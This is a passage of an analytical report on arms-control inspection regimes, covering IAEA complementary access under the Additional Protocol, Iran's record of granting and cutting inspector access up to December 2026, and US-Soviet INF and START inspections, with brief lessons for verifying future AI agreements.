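| Declared places without nuclear material, such as laboratories and equipment factories | To resolve a question or inconsistency | It must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency by other means | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine relevant production and shipping records |
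| Anywhere else in the country | The same | It must make the same effort at neighbouring places or by other means | Take environmental samples first; look around and measure radiation only if these leave the question open |

The last row covers almost any location, but at first inspectors there can do little more than collect samples of dust, soil, water or plants. Sampling works well for nuclear inspections because nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran after complementary access in 2019 and 2020. Samples would reveal much less about an office where engineers designed a weapon on computers, or about an AI training run.

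Inspectors also need the Board's agreement, and must consult the state, before using new techniques at declared places. Algeria, Egypt and several other countries had wanted each host to approve each new technique. Germany objected that inspectors could then use some methods in one country but not in another. The committee understood the Board's agreement to mean a review without objection, so no formal vote is needed. At undeclared places, the host must agree.

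### Notice and the chance to explain

The IAEA must normally give the state at least 24 hours' notice. The notice must be in writing and state the reason for the visit and what inspectors intend to do. Inspectors may come only during working hours, and the state may send escorts as long as they do not delay the inspectors. States also agree to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a government cannot use a visa application to delay a visit.

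Inspectors who are already on a nuclear site for a routine visit can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice. The secretariat originally asked for no notice at all. It argued that making an inspector wait 24 hours to see behind a door in a control room, for example, would be unreasonable, but accepted that a disused building across the site might take longer to open. Syria and Egypt wanted at least 48 hours' notice for every visit.

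Inspectors can give less than two hours' notice in exceptional circumstances, and the agency decides what counts as exceptional. Japan accepted the clause on the understanding that it covered cases such as "hot pursuit". The secretariat thought that phrase was too dramatic and wanted the clause to also cover cases where an inspector simply sees something puzzling.

Field trials suggested that short notice was practical. Inspectors got into other places on a site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. But the hosts had agreed to take part in the trials, so the results are weak evidence of how a government with something to hide would act. Two hours' notice, or even 24, may be too short to clean every trace of uranium from a workshop.

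When the agency seeks access to resolve a question or inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain first. It can request access before hearing the explanation if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to reply. Many discrepancies have innocent causes, and this procedure lets a government correct one without publicly defending itself. But it also shows a dishonest government what has caught the agency's attention.

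Brazil proposed that only a "significant" inconsistency should justify access. The committee rejected this because a state could then delay a visit by disputing whether the inconsistency was significant. It also rejected a South Korean proposal that decisions to take environmental samples at other places be based only on what states had reported and what inspectors had seen on earlier visits. The agency may therefore use any information it has, including press reports and intelligence from other governments.

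### Managed access: Article 7

A host can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It may tell the agency in advance where it expects to need these protections. Rosenthal and colleagues report that states did this easily in the trials and that it helped avoid surprises.

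The list of grounds for managed access does not include national security. Germany and Australia at first wanted to add classified information or national security, but the Netherlands warned that a state could then label whatever it wanted as classified. The United States, drawing on its experience of inspections with the Soviet Union, also argued for a short list and cautioned against making everything subject to managed access.

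Any arrangements the state and the agency make must allow the agency to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece wanted the text to say that the agency decides which activities are necessary for this. The chairman replied that everyone already understood it that way. So the agency has the final say on what is necessary, unlike chemical weapons inspectors. The negotiators put this only in the record of their meetings. If a state still refuses access, the agency can go to the Board and, through it, the Security Council.

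### Sampling over wide areas: Article 9

Sampling at one place requires inspectors to know roughly where to look. Article 9 would let them collect air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of locations to check a region for signs of secret nuclear work. China questioned whether the method worked and raised concerns about security, confidentiality and cost. European governments worried that rivers and winds could carry traces across their borders from legitimate nuclear facilities in neighbouring countries.

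The committee therefore included the method but postponed its use. The Board must first approve the method and its procedures, and the agency must consult the state concerned. Belgium questioned whether states should agree to something whose implications nobody yet knew. The secretariat answered that including it now would avoid amending the protocol later if the technology improved.

### How widely the protocol applies

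By March 2009, 90 NPT members had an Additional Protocol in force. On 30 June 2025, 144 states had one, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material (IAEA, 2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to at least 146.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Complementary access accounts for only a small part of that total, but it is a normal part of inspectors' work.

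A government with nothing to hide has a reason to welcome visits, because they can help it obtain the agency's "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency can draw this conclusion when it has checked a country's declaration and found no sign of diverted or undeclared material. As of the EU's June 2026 statement, it had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

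The protocol's main weakness is that the most worrying states can stay out of it. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. In October 2024 the James Martin Center listed Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela as states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate one. Some of these governments have stayed out because they consider ordinary safeguards sufficient, while Egypt refuses to take on new obligations until Israel joins the NPT or the region agrees to ban nuclear weapons.

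### Why inspectors use this right and not a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection needs a government willing to accuse another, but IAEA staff decide when to seek complementary access. A government with intelligence about a suspicious building can pass it to the agency privately, without publicly risking its reputation if the visit finds nothing. The agency takes on some of the risk, since it has to judge whether the intelligence is reliable and may face complaints that it is acting for a rival state.

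A visit need not imply suspicion, and the protocol avoids the word "inspection". The agency can selectively check places on nuclear sites without having found a discrepancy, so outsiders can infer little from a request. Visits elsewhere do require a question or inconsistency, but it can be as minor as an unclear entry in a declaration.

Complementary access is also cheap. The secretariat told negotiators it would normally combine visits to other buildings on a site with routine inspections to save money. No other state can vote to block a particular request, but if the agency abused its powers, the Board could restrain it through the budget or by instructing the director general.

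Complementary access and challenge inspections serve different purposes, however. The closest nuclear equivalent of a challenge inspection is the special inspection, which has also been very rare. Requesting either one seems to start a political confrontation. Complementary access avoids most of that because inspectors use it earlier, to address smaller doubts. But its use has not shown that inspectors could enter a place that a government was determined to keep closed.

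### What the nuclear-armed states accepted

The NPT does not require its five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. During the negotiations on the Additional Protocol, Russia said including these states was unrealistic because inspecting their many facilities would cost too much. But non-nuclear states did not want to accept new burdens alone, and Germany and Japan pressed for "a certain degree of parallelism". At the 1997 Board meeting that approved the model protocol, each of the five announced which measures it would take. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have approved the text without these offers.

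The final protocols differ greatly, as the James Martin Center's comparison shows.

| State | What its protocol covers | May inspectors enter? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Civilian nuclear activities, except those of direct national security significance | Yes, but the US government decides when and where to use managed access |
| Britain and France | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes, with no national security exemption |
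| China and Russia | Information on nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states | No |
| India (outside the NPT) | Information on nuclear-related exports | No |

The American protocol covers activities that have no foreign link, while the British and French protocols require one. But the United States alone can exclude a place by invoking national security, a reason that the model protocol does not allow even for managed access. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a set of papers sent to the president that year, includes a separate arrangement with the agency that lists some of the measures the United States intended to use to protect national security information.

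These exceptions do less harm than they would elsewhere, because everyone knows that the five states have nuclear weapons. Access in the United States serves mainly to help the agency develop its methods and to let the country share some of the burden it asks others to carry, not to uncover a secret weapons programme. An AI agreement that limited training runs in the United States and China would be different, because the inspectors' main task would be to check those two countries. The American terms would let the US government exclude a data center that did military work, and the Chinese terms would keep inspectors out of data centers entirely.

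President Clinton promised in 1997 that the United States would accept the whole protocol, with an exception for national security. The Senate consented in 2004, but the protocol did not take effect until January 2009. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal website, US law requires the government to give a site's owner or operator written notice before complementary access. Officials must send the notice as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA.

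## Iran: negotiated nuclear access under sanctions and attack

Iran never ratified the Additional Protocol, but it has twice agreed to follow its terms anyway, for about seven years in all. Those periods are the longest test of negotiated access in a country that many governments suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

| Period | What inspectors could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2003 | Declared facilities and nuclear material | Other places, unless Iran invited them |
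| December 2003 to February 2006, protocol applied voluntarily | Also undeclared buildings and workshops, at short notice | Most of the Parchin military complex, some officials and many original documents |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Declared facilities, and from 2014 some centrifuge workshops | Undeclared places, with few exceptions |
| January 2016 to February 2021, protocol applied under the nuclear deal | Also uranium mines, the making of centrifuge parts and some undeclared places | Weapons research that used no nuclear material |
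| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared facilities and stocks of enriched uranium | Mines, new centrifuges and undeclared places |
| Since June 2025 | Some undamaged facilities, with long gaps | The bombed facilities and the most highly enriched uranium |

### Voluntary access, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 the press reported that Iran had a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The IAEA asked to visit them in September but did not get in until the end of February 2003. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt 2008), by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes more delays that year. At a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, Iran said it had no keys to one building. It gave full access in May but allowed no sampling until August, after considerable rebuilding. At Lashkar Ab'ad, Iran dismantled a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers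 in May and moved it elsewhere before inspectors arrived in August.

These delays are weak evidence about the protocol, because Iran had not yet signed it. Iran signed in December 2003, during talks with Britain, France and Germany. Inspectors then had wider access, but Iran still restricted what they could learn. It limited their photography and insisted on recording meetings itself, keeping the tapes in Iran under IAEA seal. In 2005 it would not let them interview two officials who had bought equipment for a military research centre, and by May 2008 inspectors had still not met one of the two.

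Goldschmidt also points to a gap in the protocol itself, which sets a minimum notice period but no deadline for the host to let inspectors in.

In September 2005 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported the case to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month.

### The 24-day procedure

In July 2015 Iran concluded a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a cap of 3.67% on uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to let inspectors monitor uranium mining for 25 years and the making of centrifuge parts for 20 years.

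The deal supplied the deadline that the protocol lacked. Paragraphs 74 to 78 of its first annex set out how the IAEA could get into an undeclared place, including a military one:

1. The IAEA tells Iran what worries it and asks for an explanation. This step has no time limit.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it requests access in writing and gives its reasons. The 24 days start here.
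3. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days from the request to agree on access or on some other way to settle the concern.
4. If they fail, the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's members, has 7 days to consider the matter. Five of its eight members can decide what Iran must do.
5. Iran has 3 more days to do it.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together held the five votes needed for approval, so they could outvote Iran even if Russia and China supported it, but only if all five agreed. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, the other four no longer had enough votes on their own. The commission could also accept an arrangement that did not let inspectors in.

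If Iran still refused, another member could take the case through up to 35 more days of talks and then to the Security Council. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal in July 2015, the Council's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless it voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The whole process could take about three months from the first request for access to the return of sanctions.

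### Would the evidence last 24 days?

In April 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, had said that he expected anytime, anywhere access. Critics of the deal held its supporters to that phrase. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, compared the procedure to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. Moniz and other defenders answered that no one can reliably clean up the traces of nuclear work in that time. They also pointed out that the protocol alone would have let Iran argue over access indefinitely.

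How good the first answer is depends on what inspectors are looking for.

| Evidence | Could Iran remove it in 24 days? | What happened in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Particles from processing uranium | Probably not all of them | Samples from Kalaye showed enriched uranium despite the rebuilding |
| Machines and the uranium itself | Yes, unless the plant is large | Iran emptied the laser plant before inspectors arrived |
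| Buildings and soil | Partly, but satellites may see the work | Iran altered a suspect site at Parchin for years |
| Traces of explosive tests without nuclear material | Often | Inspectors could not settle what had happened at Parchin |
| Papers and computer files | Yes, within hours | Israel seized a secret archive in Tehran in 2018 that inspectors had never found |

The defenders were right about uranium. Inspectors took samples in 2020 at two of the undeclared sites, which had been in use around 2003, and still found man-made uranium particles. This covers the most important case, because Iran could not make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and a secret enrichment plant would be hard to scrub clean.

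Their position was weaker on weapon design, because engineers can test a detonator without handling any uranium, and 24 days is enough time to clear out an office.

Iran's conduct in 2020 also casts doubt on the deadline. The IAEA requested access to those two places in January under the protocol, but Iran did not admit inspectors until August and September, after the Board had criticised it. The 24-day procedure did not shorten the wait. The agency had not invoked it, and the United States had by then left the commission.

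### Parchin

Iran makes explosives and munitions at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran. When the IAEA became interested in the site in 2004, Iran was applying the protocol, but the agency asked for a voluntary "visit" instead of complementary access. According to Goldschmidt, the agency did so because inspectors on a visit could look around at once instead of only taking samples.

The IAEA had identified four areas of interest. In January 2005 Iran let it choose one to visit and asked it to limit the number of buildings. Inspectors chose five buildings. They returned that November and found nothing of concern on either visit.

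In 2011 the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin for explosive tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. The agency had lacked information about where to look in 2005. The building was outside the four areas its inspectors identified that year, so they would have missed it even with free access to all four.

The IAEA asked for access to the building in early 2012, and Iran refused for more than three years. Meanwhile, satellite pictures showed Iranians removing soil, changing buildings and laying asphalt. In September 2015 Iran allowed sampling. Iranian technicians took the samples by wiping surfaces while the IAEA monitored them, and Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, went into the building afterwards. Critics objected that a suspect was collecting its own evidence. That would be a serious flaw if inspectors could not choose where to sample or watch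 the work, but the agency said its procedures had kept the samples authentic.

The delay did more damage to verification. Inspectors found no chamber, and the samples contained two particles that appeared to be man-made natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that the work there since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. The Board then closed its investigation of Iran's past weapons work, which cleared the way for sanctions relief.

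### Stronger powers over states in breach

Goldschmidt had proposed a remedy for such delays in 2008. The Security Council would adopt a standing resolution covering any state that the IAEA found in breach of its safeguards agreement. If the agency asked, the Council would order that state, under Chapter VII, to accept a temporary protocol that gave the agency wider powers.

Inspectors would get access to places, people and documents within 24 hours. They could record interviews, take photographs, use their own transport and immediately look around an undeclared site. The host could still use managed access at military sites. If the host had not cooperated fully after 60 days, the Council would order it to stop enriching uranium, and if it persisted, all states would have to stop supplying it with military equipment. The extra powers would end once the Board was satisfied.

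Goldschmidt thinks such a rule would most likely have brought Iran before the Council in November 2003 instead of February 2006, because Iran could no longer have used its cooperation as a bargaining chip. But the rule might have made referral harder, because a Board member that disliked the automatic penalties could have resisted finding Iran in breach at all.

The veto is a bigger obstacle, because a permanent member could still vote against a later resolution even though the draft says that the Council "shall forthwith adopt" each one. Resolution 2231 avoided this problem by making sanctions return unless the Council voted otherwise. Russia and China accepted that arrangement for one country, as part of a deal that also lifted sanctions. Renewed sanctions could punish Iran for keeping a building closed, but they could not get inspectors inside.

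### From the American withdrawal to the strikes of June 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits a year later. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop applying the protocol unless sanctions relief resumed. The government stopped applying it in February 2021.

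Inspectors could still visit the declared plants. In November 2024 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz were under regular inspection (IAEA, 2024). Inspectors could therefore measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they had lost track of how many centrifuges it was building and where it kept them.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the nuclear sites. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

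Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the law took effect on 2 July. The law made inspections conditional on the safety of nuclear sites and scientists, and gave the Supreme National Security Council the power to approve inspections. The safeguards agreement contains no such condition. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) notes.

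### Cairo and the return of UN sanctions

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Grossi said the terms covered every facility, including the bombed ones. Araghchi said they gave no immediate access beyond what Iran had already approved, and that they would lapse if UN sanctions returned.

By then Britain, France and Germany had already started the Resolution 2231 procedure for restoring sanctions, on 28 August. They had offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Security Council failed to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of the month. Russia and China rejected the restoration as invalid. The restored resolutions also require Iran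 to suspend enrichment, but the European Union complained a year later that Iran had not let the IAEA check whether it had done so.

Inspectors kept some access at first. In November 2025 Grossi reported that they had been to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025). But nobody had checked the enriched uranium for five months (Iran International, *IAEA urges Iran to restore full access to nuclear sites*, 2025). On 20 November the Board demanded information on the uranium without delay, and Araghchi declared the Cairo arrangement over. Iran's ambassador to the agency blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the situation (Najafi, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025).

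### The 2026 war and the argument over "100 percent inspections"

American and Iranian envoys met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 and agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

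In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting and gave themselves 60 days, with a possible extension, to reach a final deal. AFP's *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) says Iran's enriched uranium will at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides still had to agree on the mechanism and schedule. Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) says a binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal. The negotiators therefore planned to put the Council's authority behind terms that Iran had accepted.

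Within days the two sides contradicted each other about inspections. Vice-President Vance announced that inspectors would return, according to Axios' *Iran to allow UN nuclear inspectors back in, Vance says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran to allow nuclear inspections by UN, US officials, Steve Witkoff says* reported that Witkoff, the American envoy, said Grossi could even bring American inspectors. Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for any inspection. President Trump replied that the Iranians were wrong and that "we have it down 100 percent inspections", according to PBS's *U.S. and Iran at odds over nuclear inspections*.

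That was the closest the talks came in public to a demand for anytime-anywhere access, and Trump presented it as something Iran had already conceded. But the memorandum's nuclear paragraph contains no right of entry and no date for a first visit.

Grossi argued more carefully that inspections were "going to happen" because supervising the uranium was impossible without inspecting it, according to Associated Press' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered that inspections would come only under a final agreement and after practical steps to end all sanctions, ANI's *Iran* (2026) reported. His position was defensible under the wording of the memorandum, which left the arrangements for the uranium to later talks. But Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to give the IAEA access, regardless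 of the memorandum.

### Access in December 2026

There was still no final deal in December. Inspectors made no visits in the months before the Board met in September and reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The quarter's only inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

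Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October. The following month he asked for less, suggesting "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. His report said the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

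Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. The state broadcaster PressTV summed up Iran's position at the November Board meeting in the headline *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised talks, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

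In September, Iran had called routine inspections under attack "materially impracticable", according to PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The Bushehr visit a few days later weakens that claim, and the IAEA says no technical obstacle keeps its inspectors from the bombed sites. Iran's fear of helping its attackers is harder to dismiss. Finding the surviving uranium would establish its location, and the United States, which has bombed these sites, was offering up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. As in Iraq, a government would give the same reason for keeping inspectors out whether it had something to hide or feared an air strike.

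### What pressure gained and what it cost

Iran has often answered pressure by cutting access.

| Pressure on Iran | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| February 2006: the IAEA Board reports it to the Security Council | Stops applying the protocol the same month |
| 23 December 2006: first UN sanctions | Objects to 38 inspectors on 17 January and declines to approve 10 replacements |
| 24 March 2007: further UN sanctions | Withdraws five days later from a rule on giving early notice of new facilities |
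| June 2022: the Board criticises it | Removes 27 IAEA cameras |
| June 2025: Israeli and American strikes | Suspends cooperation by law on 2 July |
| September to November 2025: UN sanctions return and the Board demands information | Ends the Cairo arrangement |

The five-day gap in 2007 is hard to explain as coincidence, but the timing does not prove that pressure caused every cut. Iran may have wanted some of them anyway and waited for a pretext.

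Sanctions and threats helped to obtain access when other governments offered something in return. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 when it faced possible referral to the Security Council and European governments were offering talks. It accepted the 2015 terms to end sanctions that were damaging its economy. The threat to restore those sanctions may also have encouraged it to agree to the Cairo terms. Once the sanctions were restored, Iran had less reason to keep to the Cairo terms.

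The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, which no inspection could have done, but they have not brought inspectors into any of the bombed sites. IAEA guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched uranium, and by mid-November 2026 inspectors had missed about 17 in a row. Iran had told the agency in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the attack began but cancelled the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

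## American and Soviet inspections of each other: access by equal exchange

The United States and the Soviet Union each granted inspection access in return for access to the other, whereas Iran granted it in return for relief from sanctions. Neither superpower could have forced the other to agree. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of these missiles within three years of the treaty taking effect, according to Brookings (2016).

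### From any suspect site to a fixed list

The United States first asked for far more access than it obtained. On 12 March 1987 its negotiators in Geneva proposed short-notice inspections of any suspect site, with no right of refusal. An American official, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, conceded that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters. The official expected both sides to show restraint, because the United States would then demand to see KGB headquarters. Few American officials thought that Moscow would accept the whole package.

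The Soviets turned out to be willing to accept inspections. In April a Soviet negotiator, Alexei Obukhov, called for "verification and inspection everywhere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*. That month Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state stricter verification than the United States was prepared for, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019). In July he agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, replacing a plan that let each side keep 100 warheads on them.

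On 25 August the United States presented a much narrower inspection plan. Officials said a total ban was easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported. A single missile found after the deadline proves a violation of a ban, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit have to count the whole force. But a government can hide missiles at an unlisted site under either rule, and inspections of suspect sites were meant to deter that.

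The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988) gives another reason. Officials weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against the disadvantages of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive facilities and private property, and decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served the United States better. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some allies had resisted the original proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

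Gorbachev's July concession made verification simpler and also made Soviet inspections a real prospect, so it is unclear from the timing which reason mattered more. Four years later, the United States retreated in the chemical weapons talks, and no such simplification could explain that retreat. This suggests that fear of being inspected mattered a good deal.

The final treaty did not include a right to inspect any place at any time. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspections, said in 1988 that it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime", according to the agency's official history (Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). The National Security Archive nonetheless describes the treaty's inspections as based on the "any time and place" proposal of March 1987.

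### What inspectors could do at a listed site

The treaty opened 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones to inspection, including bases in allied countries. Starting in July 1988, teams of ten inspectors had 60 days to check the declared numbers at every site. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the treaty's first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

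Inspectors named the site only after they had landed in the country, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. Soviet negotiators had at first opposed the short notice, saying they needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They had also wanted inspectors only to count the missiles the host showed them, but the Americans insisted on letting inspectors look for hidden ones. Under the final text, inspectors could examine any structure or container on the site large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher.

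That size rule largely served the same purpose as managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors had no right to open a filing cabinet, because it cannot hold a missile, so nobody had to negotiate over it on site.

American planners expected inspections on this scale to require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The five Western European countries where the United States kept the missiles also had to agree to admit Soviet inspectors, and they did. An AI agreement would need similar consent if it covered American or Chinese computing sites in other countries.

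### Watching the factory gate

The August plan had dropped permanent monitors at missile factories, since a total ban would leave no legal production to watch. The Soviet Union revived the idea in October 1987 by offering to let the Americans monitor its plant at Votkinsk. It was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile, there, and it disclosed that the missile's first stage looked much like that of the SS-20, its main banned missile.

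The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk for up to 13 years, watching the exits day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. According to Harahan, they could weigh, measure and scan any rail car leaving the plant that was big and heavy enough to carry an SS-20. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and an SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so a scan through the canister could tell the two missiles apart. Eight times a year, inspectors could pick a canister and look inside.

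This was enough because the ban concerned only what came out of the factory. A finished missile has to leave the plant to be of military use, it is too large to smuggle out, and its dimensions identify it. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its designs and production methods secret without weakening the check.

The eight openings were a backup in case someone fooled the scanner. Suppose 50 canisters left in a year and 10 of them held banned missiles. Eight random openings would find at least one with a probability of 1 − C(40, 8)/C(50, 8), or 86%. If only one canister held a banned missile, the openings would find it just 16% of the time, but one extra missile would have added little to the Soviet arsenal.

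Gate monitors could not rule out a secret assembly line somewhere else, or SS-20s hidden among the SS-25s already at bases. The United States relied on satellites to check for both. The treaty let it ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the sliding garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles so that satellites could see them.

In exchange, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile and still made other rocket motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and inspectors could check the cargo of only those large enough to carry a Pershing II's first stage. The United States was not building a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so there was less to verify at Magna than at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union was allowed monitors at Magna mainly because the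 United States had them at Votkinsk.

### The later treaties and the end of inspections

The two countries went on to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces under START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010.

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| What it limited | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total |
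| Main yearly quota for each side | 20 short-notice inspections, later 15 and then 10 | 15 to check declared data and 10 to check warhead numbers | 18, of which 10 were at bases with deployed weapons |
| Monitors at factory gates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last inspections | 2001 | 2009 | 2020 |

Under both later treaties, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. The host kept the warheads under covers, but these did not hide the number, which was all the inspectors needed.

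Inspections under the INF Treaty ended 18 years before the United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned cruise missile. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which he says include those of the INF Treaty and both START treaties. That record is encouraging, but inspections were not solely responsible for it. The United States detected the cruise missile through its own intelligence, after its inspectors had lost their right to visit.

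New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that some people were calling it a "zombie" treaty after Putin halted access that year. Russia also stopped sharing data on its forces, and the United States responded in kind. A reciprocal agreement can break down this way, as each side withdraws what the other has withdrawn.

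The United States could still monitor Russia from a distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States judged that Russia had not far exceeded the limits, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. The uncertainty is understandable, because satellites can be used to count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile.

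New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year without verification, but the United States never formally replied. China declined to join disarmament talks, saying the two larger nuclear powers should make cuts first. The Federation of American Scientists considered it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors would work on one another's territory any time soon.

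In November President Trump said that inspections could take place in the United States, Russia and China as part of possible nuclear cuts, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there was no basis for saying that formal negotiations would start soon, according to the state news agency Sputnik. The three governments were also reportedly discussing a commitment to restrict the use of AI in their nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026)). Such a commitment would be harder to inspect than a limit on missiles because it concerns software inside each country's most secret systems.

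### How unusual these treaties were

At a two-day event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Chennery and colleagues compared arms control agreements using the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms and found that the parties to two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the share at 95%, though they count 33 treaties in the database rather than 31. In treaties with more members, international bodies do the inspecting in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that two governments can organise mutual visits, while treaties with many members need a common inspectorate to coordinate them.

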